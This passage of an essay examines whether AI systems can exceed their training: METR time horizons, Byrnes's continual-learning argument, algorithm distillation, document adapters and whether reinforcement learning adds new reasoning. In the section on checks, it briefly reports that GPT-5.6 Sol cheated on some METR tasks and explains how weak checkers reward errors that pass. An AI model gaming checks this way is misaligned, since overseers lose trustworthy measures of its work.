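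Ordinary work is a harder test than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

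The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One could fit these failures into (1 − e)^n by assuming a much higher e for judgement than for programming, but task length would then explain little about the failures, and one would still have to explain why judgement is so hard for these models.

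## Can a system trained by imitation go on learning by itself?

A scientist who spends ten years on a problem may learn things that nobody could have taught at the start. To do the same, an AI system would need continual learning, which means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills after its initial training, with each piece building on earlier ones. Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that imitation can't provide this, because a model can learn to imitate people who know a subject but not the process by which they learned it.

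### A frozen copy of a learner

Byrnes's standard example of a learner is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that plays Atari games. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for changing its weights based on what happens. It starts from random weights and gets better the longer it runs, without seeing an expert play. Byrnes thinks people learn in a broadly similar way.

He then imagines an attempt to copy this learner:

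1. A deep Q-network plays the game Breakout, improving over a million steps, and someone records all of it.
2. A transformer trains on the record, predicting each move from what came before.
3. Its developers freeze its weights and let it play on by making the moves it predicts.

The deep Q-network would go on improving over the next 10 million moves. Byrnes says the transformer would not, even if its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could hold every move. The network improves by changing its weights, with each change building on the last. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it would have to reproduce those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

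An ideal imitator could go on learning by itself. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical idealisation that needs unlimited computation, considers every possible program and favours short ones that fit the data. One of those programs is the deep Q-network together with its learning rule, so the ideal imitator would eventually find it and run it. Training a transformer searches a far narrower space, limited to what a transformer of that size can compute with fixed weights, and at best finds the closest approximation. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it and change real weights, which is no longer imitation learning.

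Byrnes applies this to a person he calls Joe. A language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, and as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that many people have written about. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate Joe's learning over that month in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field that nobody has written about.

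One reader objected that a model could learn, by imitation, to run a learning algorithm. Byrnes agreed in principle. If programmers supply a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, imitation could find the settings that match a given teacher. But he noted that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms have had to set only about 100 bits, the amount of information in a dozen characters of program code.

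Others blamed transformers rather than imitation. A recurrent network, which passes a large internal state from each step to the next, could keep another network's weights in that state and update them there. Byrnes accepts that this too is possible in theory, but doubts that training would find such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it. The objection is fair, since his argument depends on the weights being frozen and hardly at all on how they were trained. In fact, Byrnes believes that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either.

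He does not conclude from his argument that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He also sets aside the question of whether a system that keeps retraining its own weights would work.

### Two thought experiments

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a future AI system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has suggested that longer context windows might give models continual learning. Byrnes imagines sealing a country of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects that they would develop whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't believe that language models with fixed weights would produce anything similar, however long their context windows. But he thinks future models might match the humans over a single minute, because people can't form many new concepts in that time either.

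A reader replied that people need data too, and that babies sealed in a box for a century wouldn't even learn to speak. That is true, but Byrnes's geniuses start out educated, and the comparison gives both groups the same surroundings. Still, the need for data means that a sealed country would get further in mathematics than in medicine, since virtual patients respond only as somebody programmed them to.

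In his other thought experiment, Byrnes imagines that developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject further.

In linear algebra, a sentence about one concept, such as matrix, rank, determinant or eigenvector, usually makes sense only to a reader who knows several others. A student gets through the book because her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fifth. The model's weights stay the same as it reads. Byrnes thinks it would do no better with the private notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject.

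Nobody had run this experiment when he wrote. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worse on private codebases that have many interlocking parts and are unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit his view, but they also fit the more modest view that models, like people, do better with more relevant practice.

### Notes, cached activations and practice

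In the most detailed reply, a reader pointed out that a model doesn't have to do all its learning in one forward pass. It can write notes, such as where to look first the next time a certain kind of bug turns up. The theorems on chains of thought imply that a model that writes enough can in principle run any practical algorithm, including a learning algorithm.

Byrnes doesn't dispute this but considers it unrealistic, since a model could also emulate a computer step by step without understanding what the computer was doing. The imitation would also be very slow. If the imitated network has a million weights and updates them a million times, just writing out the new weights would take at least a trillion tokens.

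Byrnes says that ordinary notes just give the model more textbook to read. The book presumably already explains that a matrix can represent a transformation of space. If the model can't use that sentence in the book, it is hard to see why it could use it in its own notes. The reader answered that notes can suit the model better than any textbook. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that its own early layers process quickly, perhaps through analogies with material it has already learned, and to try another explanation when one fails. This is possible, but it is a guess about what training would produce, and the reader agreed that current models are bad at writing such explanations.

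The reader also argued that cached activations can substitute for changes to the weights. As a transformer processes text, each layer stores some numbers for every token and uses them when processing later tokens. Changing these stored numbers may affect how the model processes the next token in much the same way as changing the weights.

In at least one simple case the effect is exactly the same, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved. Suppose that the prompt contains N examples of inputs x_i with answers y_i, and the task is to find a matrix W such that y = Wx. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts W in small steps that reduce the error. Starting from W = 0 with step size η, one step gives

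W = (η/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ,

so the prediction for a new input x is

Wx = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x).

A simplified attention layer can compute the right-hand side. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, each scaled by how similar its input is to the new one. The transformer's weights stay the same, but it gives the same answer as a model that has just taken a training step.

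More steps require more layers. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the correct W is 2, and with η = 0.2, gradient descent brings W to 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on random problems of this type. The weights of a trained one-layer network matched the construction, apart from a difference in scale. Networks with two and five layers outperformed two and five steps of plain gradient descent, and behaved like a faster variant of it. The experiments cover only small networks and simple regression, and the team expects the results to explain a limited part of what larger models do.

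The result partly supports both sides. Activations can substitute for changed weights, as the reader said. But the number of layers limits the number of steps, whereas a deep Q-network takes millions. Byrnes cites this study when he concedes that a model might imitate a minute of learning.

He makes the same point about the textbook. A concept that the model works out in its upper layers reaches the lower layers only through the tokens it writes. If a network needs five layers to build a concept from simpler ones, a 100-layer network could stack 20 new concepts in a single pass, and would fail on a subject whose concepts form a longer chain. Nobody knows how many layers a concept really takes or how long the chain is in linear algebra, so the argument gives a reason to expect trouble but doesn't show where it starts.

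Another reader thought that training on longer tasks might solve the problem, because a model gains more from learning during a longer task. If Byrnes's wider claim is right, this would not work, because the finished model is frozen like any other. The reader who had defended notes partly agreed with Byrnes, writing that reinforcement learning can select for learning within a task but does so inefficiently, and that companies may need purpose-built algorithms for continual learning before they can automate AI research.

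Byrnes also answered the objection that his argument would have failed in the past. Ten years ago, it might have seemed just as impossible for fixed weights to imitate an expert programmer for eight hours, including getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this would be learning for a person but not for a model that has seen two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read day and night. A person who had read that much could do the work by combining familiar pieces. He may be right, but one can describe almost any success afterward as a combination of familiar pieces. The claim therefore needs a test case that both sides accept beforehand, and the linear algebra experiment could be one.

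Even if Byrnes is right about new concepts, AI research may not need many of them. The defender of notes argued that statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and that many improvements to AI are possible with these alone. Byrnes's view allows for this, and he expects that somebody will eventually invent an algorithm for real continual learning. If existing concepts were enough to find it, language models might find it first, and current methods would then have passed the supposed ceiling.

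### Algorithm distillation

Some researchers have tried to use imitation to teach what Byrnes says it can't. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded the training of reinforcement learning programs on thousands of small tasks, from the first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of the record that covered several attempts. Because play improves over each record, the transformer seemingly has to work out how a learner would improve next to predict the actions well. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

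In the simplest of these, Dark Room, an agent starts each 20-move attempt in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and earns a reward for reaching an invisible goal, which stays in the same square across attempts. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be in any of the 81 squares, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and the training records covered fewer than 2,000.

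The frozen transformer improved from attempt to attempt in every environment, came close to perfect play on Key-to-Door, and needed less experience than the programs it had imitated. It learned a nearly optimal strategy only when its context window held two to four attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* gives a simpler explanation, which Byrnes finds convincing. If an earlier attempt in the input ended with a reward, the agent can return to the square where that attempt ended. Otherwise, it can wander. A transformer could pick up this rule from the records without acquiring any general ability to learn. The rule would also explain why the version trained on experts failed, since experts always succeed and their records contain no example of what to do after a failure.

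The critique shows that this rule is enough to produce the result, not that the transformer follows it. There is very little to learn, since locating the goal among 81 squares takes 6.3 bits of information, and locating both the key and the door takes 12.7.

Another of the experiments is slightly better evidence of general learning. The transformer chose 100 times among ten slot machines, with rewards mostly on odd-numbered machines in training and mostly on even-numbered ones in the test. It still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it hadn't simply memorised which machines to favour, although keeping count of which machines give rewards is also a simple rule.

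Byrnes proposes a better test, in which researchers would cut off the records well before the original learner stops improving and see whether the imitator goes on to discover strategies that are not in the records. He knows of no experiment in which this has happened. In the experiments by Laskin and colleagues, the original programs ended slightly ahead of the transformer that imitated them. One reader pointed to later work in which an imitator seemed to overtake its teacher, but then agreed that the graph showed only the teacher's early attempts and that the imitator had probably also trained on later ones.

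Algorithm distillation might still work. A shortcut is easier to learn than a learning algorithm when there are only a few similar tasks, but with enough very different tasks, one general algorithm might be easier to learn than a separate shortcut for each. Another reader expected any success to come from larger models and more varied tasks.

### Writing documents into the weights

Newer methods do change a model's weights after its initial training, and quickly. Many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

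W′ = W + αBA

Here α is a scaling factor. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the thin matrices are 8 wide, this adapter has 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W.

To put a document into an adapter, developers can use context distillation. They train the model, without the document, to give the answers it would give with the document in the prompt. Formally, they minimise

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) ),

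where c is the document, x a question, y an answer, p the original model and p′ the adapted one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Ordinary context distillation needs a new round of training for every document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a document and produce the adapter directly. In one test, they hid a four-digit number in filler text. The network had been trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times as many as the model could read at once. On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the original model got with the passage in its prompt. The update took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds and scored lower.

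This is useful, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection. The method is designed to reproduce what the model already does with the document in its prompt. If a model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in the prompt, even a perfect adapter would reproduce that failure.

Repeating the process might change this. A model that had absorbed the first chapter into its weights could read the second with early layers that already represented matrices, which is how Byrnes's student gets through the book. Charakorn and colleagues instead split a long document into chunks, compute an adapter for each chunk independently, and join the adapters, so the model processes each chunk without using what it learned from the one before.

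*Internalizer* (October 2026) describes a network that uses adapters to write documents into DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times as large as any earlier target. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's first guess at the next token was right 84.9% of the time when it was given the correct preceding text, about 22 percentage points above the unmodified model's rate. This measures how well the model remembers the wording. The developers have not yet tested whether the adapters improve its work on real tasks.

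### Retraining, and what would count as learning

Developers can also continue the training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its Composer model with reinforcement learning on users' sessions as often as every five hours. The traditional worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its skill at old ones.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an overview by a researcher in the field, argues that scale has greatly reduced catastrophic forgetting. Developers already put language models through several very different kinds of training in a row, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before. Chan suggests in a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that a model that can tell from its context which task it is doing may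 be able to limit its updates to the relevant weights.

According to the overview, the main ability models still lack is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models often learn a new task well within one context, but there is no general method for carrying that learning into later contexts. The overview adds that models may not need continual learning to have new insights.

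*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar case, comparing systems that work this way to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, though it notes that the model's weights stay frozen. Both may be right about most paid work but wrong about open-ended research, where the written memory would have to explain concepts that were absent from the model's training data.

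Byrnes's own criterion is strict, and he excludes some methods that change the weights.

| Method | What changes after initial training | Does Byrnes count it as continual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer contexts, notes and retrieval | The model's input | No |
| Gradient steps within a forward pass (von Oswald and colleagues) | Activations | No, though they may imitate a few steps of it |
| Algorithm distillation (Laskin and colleagues) | The model's input | No |
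| Adapters made from documents (Charakorn and colleagues) | An addition to the weights | No |
| The same for a larger model (*Internalizer*) | An addition to the weights | Presumably not, for the same reason |
| A model that keeps training on its own output | The weights | Yes, but he doubts that it would get far |

It is harder to say whether a system learns by itself when a company regularly retrains it. One reader pointed out that ChatGPT has learned a good deal from its mistakes over the years, if its successive versions count as one system. But people decided what each version should learn, so the system didn't learn without human help.

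The last row of the table matters most to whether current methods have a ceiling. Those methods include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and running them again on new data involves no new learning principle. So Byrnes could be right about every frozen model, and current methods could still have no ceiling. To conclude that they have one, he also needs the claim that a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. He believes this claim but treats it as outside his argument.

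A reader doubted this claim and pointed to a recent system that had made progress in mathematics in what looked like a human way. Byrnes answered that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without such a program. He ended by saying that time would tell.

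## Does reinforcement learning raise the ceiling or only sharpen the model?

A model that trains against a proof checker such as Lean can earn a reward for a proof that no person has thought of. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models abilities they lacked or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to get past the limits of imitation by learning from their own experience. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told Patel that language models learn what a person did in a situation but not the result, so nothing in their training makes one thing right to say and another wrong. Patel suggested that imitation could still be a good starting point, because a model that gets some answers right can then learn from its successes. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful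 in principle, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers get locked into that approach and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs. Silver has argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to build AI that surpasses human knowledge, according to Fortune (2026), and has left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

The historical model for this view is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, saw no human games at all. It knew the rules, began with random moves, and became stronger than AlphaGo by repeating one cycle:

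1. A network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which makes the next search stronger.

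A later version, AlphaZero, also learned chess. Sutton, who plays chess, admired how it sacrificed pieces for long-term positional advantage. Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play both games. But they also say that programs of this kind never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models cover a far wider range of tasks, so the hope is to combine that range with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

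### Base models catch up when they get more tries

To test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, researchers compare a model before and after the training, giving both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. After training, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 60% of the problems on each attempt, and it never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@256 falls to 60%. The base model has the higher pass@k once k reaches 92.

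Real models behave somewhat like this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then did better. On one set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

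The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model itself, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. After 450 training steps, the scores had changed as follows:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held back | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
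| MATH500, an easier set | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

On AIME, an American school competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from 2024 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes good reasoning more likely but adds no new reasoning, so the base model sets the limit. Distillation, which trains a small model to copy a stronger one, improved the small model's results at every number of attempts they tested, so it did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

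The conclusion is too strong for the data. One of the six training algorithms slightly raised pass@256 on all three sets, and in a sample of programming problems the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't, though it failed four that the base model had solved. As evidence that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning, the team used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model rates a text, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model. But the average can be low even if the base model would almost never produce a crucial step. If a 1,000-token answer contains a single token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

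### Ability or guessing?

A model with 256 attempts might get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one, and 1,024 guesses have about a 64% chance. Guessing could also favour the base model in the comparison, since its answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved to check whether it was valid. On school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest questions, and the trained model to 23. For AIME, the researchers first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Of the 6 remaining questions they could judge, the base model had valid solutions to 5 and the trained model to 4.

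Even a solution that passes such a check can be partly lucky. The paper prints two AIME answers as examples of correct reasoning by a base model. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a guess, but a different error would have made it wrong.

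Programming results are better evidence, because passing a full set of tests by chance is nearly impossible. The base models caught up there too, so guessing probably inflates the mathematics results but doesn't explain the overall pattern.

Even genuine success at large k is hard to use without a way to identify the right answers. The base model in the illustration gives two or three right answers among its 256, and a user without a checker can't tell which they are. That model is more useful than its trained version if a proof checker is available, but otherwise the trained version is far better, since it is right 54% of the time on a single try. Much open-ended research has no such checker, so even training that only sharpens a model may raise what it can achieve there, if the sharpening carries over to that kind of work.

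### Why practice narrows a model's range

The most common training algorithms compare a model's attempts with each other. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and each attempt gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (their standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others score about −0.4 each. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it could learn the most from them. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts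 at it give no signal.

AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because even a game between two players who move at random ends with a winner. A program that outputs random tokens almost never produces a correct proof, so a language model has to start from imitation. According to Yue and colleagues, the base model's learned patterns make success possible, but attempts that depart from those patterns are mostly nonsense, so training makes them less likely.

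Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also make rare solutions disappear. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise the figure, but it makes the model favour the approaches it already uses most. Because the same weights serve every problem, the model may lose an unusual approach that works only on a few hard ones.

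Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, going through the problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, pass@1 on two other sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fall in pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new, since losses on some problems could hide gains on others. Early in training, the model did start solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time.

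Their other experiment is more convincing. When the team updated the model only on problems where all its attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult sets. The model can learn from these problems if each failure counts as −1 regardless of the other attempts, because training then makes its usual wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely. At least some of the narrowing therefore comes from the choice of problems and scoring rule, which developers can change.

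### Moving the boundary

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems near the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

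The results behind that small average vary widely. Reinforcement learning alone raised one model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the assisted method produced. It cut another model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. AIME has only 30 problems, but the 24-point rise still represents about seven of them. Whether reinforcement learning extends or shrinks the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend heavily on the model. Part of the assisted method's success also comes from imitation, because the teacher supplied the new approaches.

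Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range by itself. The largest experiment of this kind also suggests that it can, up to a point. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model without any human examples of reasoning. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, which the team describes as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. After the first stage of training, the model solved 84.2% of the 2026 AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 65.3% for a 104-billion-parameter model after the same stage.

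This "discovery" may be largely the model learning to reason at length. Tang and colleagues say that the base model rarely wrote step-by-step solutions and that early training had to make them more likely. They describe this as unlocking dormant pathways, which is closer to Yue's account than the word "discovery" suggests.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside help, ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model already contains. But a model can contain a solution to a greater or lesser degree, because it normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Even random typing has some chance of producing any given proof, so the useful question is whether training can make a solution common that nobody could in practice have found by sampling the base model.

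### New combinations and new strategies

In principle, reinforcement learning can raise the ceiling through many small improvements. Suppose a proof needs ten different ideas, and the base model comes up with each one 5% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10 trillion attempts. But on a simpler problem that needs only one of the ideas, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on such problems raises the rate for each idea to 90%, the model then finds the full proof 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time. Each training step only sharpens an ability the model already had, but together they let it find a proof that was practically out of reach before.

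The calculation assumes that a model that has mastered the parts can also combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that models do learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that Yuan and Chen's team found this in a controlled artificial setting by training on tasks that required combining skills.

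*Composition-RL* applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems, joining them so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Compared with training on the same kind of problems unjoined, training on pairs raised average success on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. It isn't clear that this is a new skill, because if the three parts succeed independently, a rise from 40% to 69% needs only a rise from 74% to 88% on each part.

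In an earlier test, *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills until they did well on each, often with accuracy above 69%, and then gave them problems that needed two together. The gains mostly didn't carry over. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* probably had better results because it trained on joined problems, whereas *OMEGA* left problems that needed both skills out of training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combining them.

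In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined which combinations of skills are easy to learn. Their models played Countdown, a game of reaching a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, one can make 50 with the balanced expression (2 + 3) × (4 + 6), or 54 with the nested expression 2 × (3 + (4 × 6)). After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and shapes of expression that they hadn't seen. They learned the balanced shapes first and remained weak on expressions nested to the right, like the one for 54.

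Reinforcement learning seems less able to teach a model a new strategy than a new combination of existing skills. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, built an arithmetic task with scrambled number names so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the operations and the result, which is easiest to do by undoing the operations from the end. The team first showed a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked examples of one strategy, the other or both, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

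Models that had seen both strategies soon learned which problems suited each, and got at least 95% right. Those that had seen only forward reasoning stalled at about 60%, and those with only backward reasoning at about 50%. Neither group invented the strategy it hadn't seen. This is good evidence about a small model trained for at most 1,000 steps, with eight attempts per problem and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A larger model or longer training might do better, but the reward doesn't encourage a model to look for a second strategy if none of its attempts happens to use one.

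### A check that is cheap, fast and hard to game

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts. In Yue's training run, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 problems in each of 450 steps, or about 460,000 scored answers. A computer can quickly compare that many numerical answers with known solutions. If each score needed a week-long laboratory experiment, the same training would take almost nine years, even with 1,000 experiments running at once.

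The check also has to be accurate, and more accurate as problems get harder. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the rewarded answers are correct. If it is right only once in 1,000 attempts, 9% of the rewarded answers are correct, and training mostly teaches the model to produce errors that pass the check. A small error rate in the check therefore does the most harm at the edge of a model's ability, where discoveries would have to happen. Models also exploit weak checks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on some of METR's tasks.

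Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training unusually well. Silver and Sutton's favourite example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof checker. Systems trained with such checks have since produced new proofs and useful research code. But even in mathematics, checking gets harder on difficult problems, where a correct answer can take several forms. Tang and colleagues found that fixed rules became unreliable for checking these answers, so they used a second language model to compare each answer with a reference solution. This works only when the solution is already known, so it cannot be used on open scientific questions.

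Human judges could score work that has no reference solution. Silver and Sutton think this creates its own ceiling, because a system can't find a better strategy if its judges don't recognise that the strategy is better. They would use measurements instead, such as the strength of a material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. There are plenty of things to measure, but many of them change slowly, and for many reasons besides what the system did. Next year's carbon dioxide level, for example, would be very weak evidence of whether a particular research idea was good. A simulator gives faster feedback, but a system trained in one may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

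Sutton's answer to slow rewards is to learn to predict them. If a good capture raises a chess player's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%, that increase can serve as a reward at once, before the game ends. Sutton thinks the founder of a company, who may wait ten years to be paid, learns in the same way. The method works well in chess because a program can play millions of games to the end and correct its estimates. In a young field of science, few projects have finished, so the estimate of whether a project is going well may be little better than a guess.

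He also told Patel that mathematics is a poor guide to the rest of science, because the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, while learning how the physical world behaves requires acting in it. If he is right, success at proofs shows that reinforcement learning works where the reward is good, but not that anyone can supply such a reward elsewhere.

### Do the gains carry over?

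Models could still become better researchers in fields without a good way to check answers if practice in mathematics and programming taught them habits useful everywhere, such as testing an assumption or abandoning an approach that isn't working. All the experiments above scored models on problems with known or checkable answers, so they can't directly show whether this happens.

They do give some reason for doubt. Between steps 150 and 450 of Yue's training run, pass@1 rose by 16 percentage points on the problems used in training, but by only 3 on similar problems from the same collection. MATH500 scores rose much more, but nearly all of that gain came in the first 150 steps. If later gains carry over so weakly within olympiad mathematics, we can't assume they will carry over to biology. *OMEGA*'s near-zero results on new strategies add to the doubt, though they come from older models.

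Sutton's explanation is that the usual way of training networks finds some solution to the given problems, but has no tendency to find one that generalises well. Patel objected that programming agents had got better at choosing designs that developers like, even though many designs would have met the specification. Sutton replied that nothing in the algorithms makes models generalise well, and that people keep adjusting a system until it does. But a system that generalises well after people have adjusted its training still counts as a product of current methods.

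The closest thing to a direct test is METR's finding, described earlier, that recent models did poorly on tasks that depend on judgement while they kept improving on tasks with automatic checks. We would expect this if reinforcement learning helped mainly on the kinds of task it rewarded. But METR compared different kinds of task, not the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so the training may have improved judgement too, though not enough for the models to do well.

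## Does discovery need a step that language models lack?

Reinforcement learning works best when someone has already stated the problem and can check the answer. Some researchers think the greatest discoveries begin before anyone has stated the problem, with an act of invention that neither pattern-finding nor logic can replace and that language models cannot perform.

### Three senses of discovery

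People use the word "discovery" for at least three achievements:

- Solving a stated problem, where somebody has already posed the question and said what would count as an answer. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an example.
- Recombining known concepts, where all the ideas exist but nobody has put them together.
- Proposing a new concept or question, such as Einstein's idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

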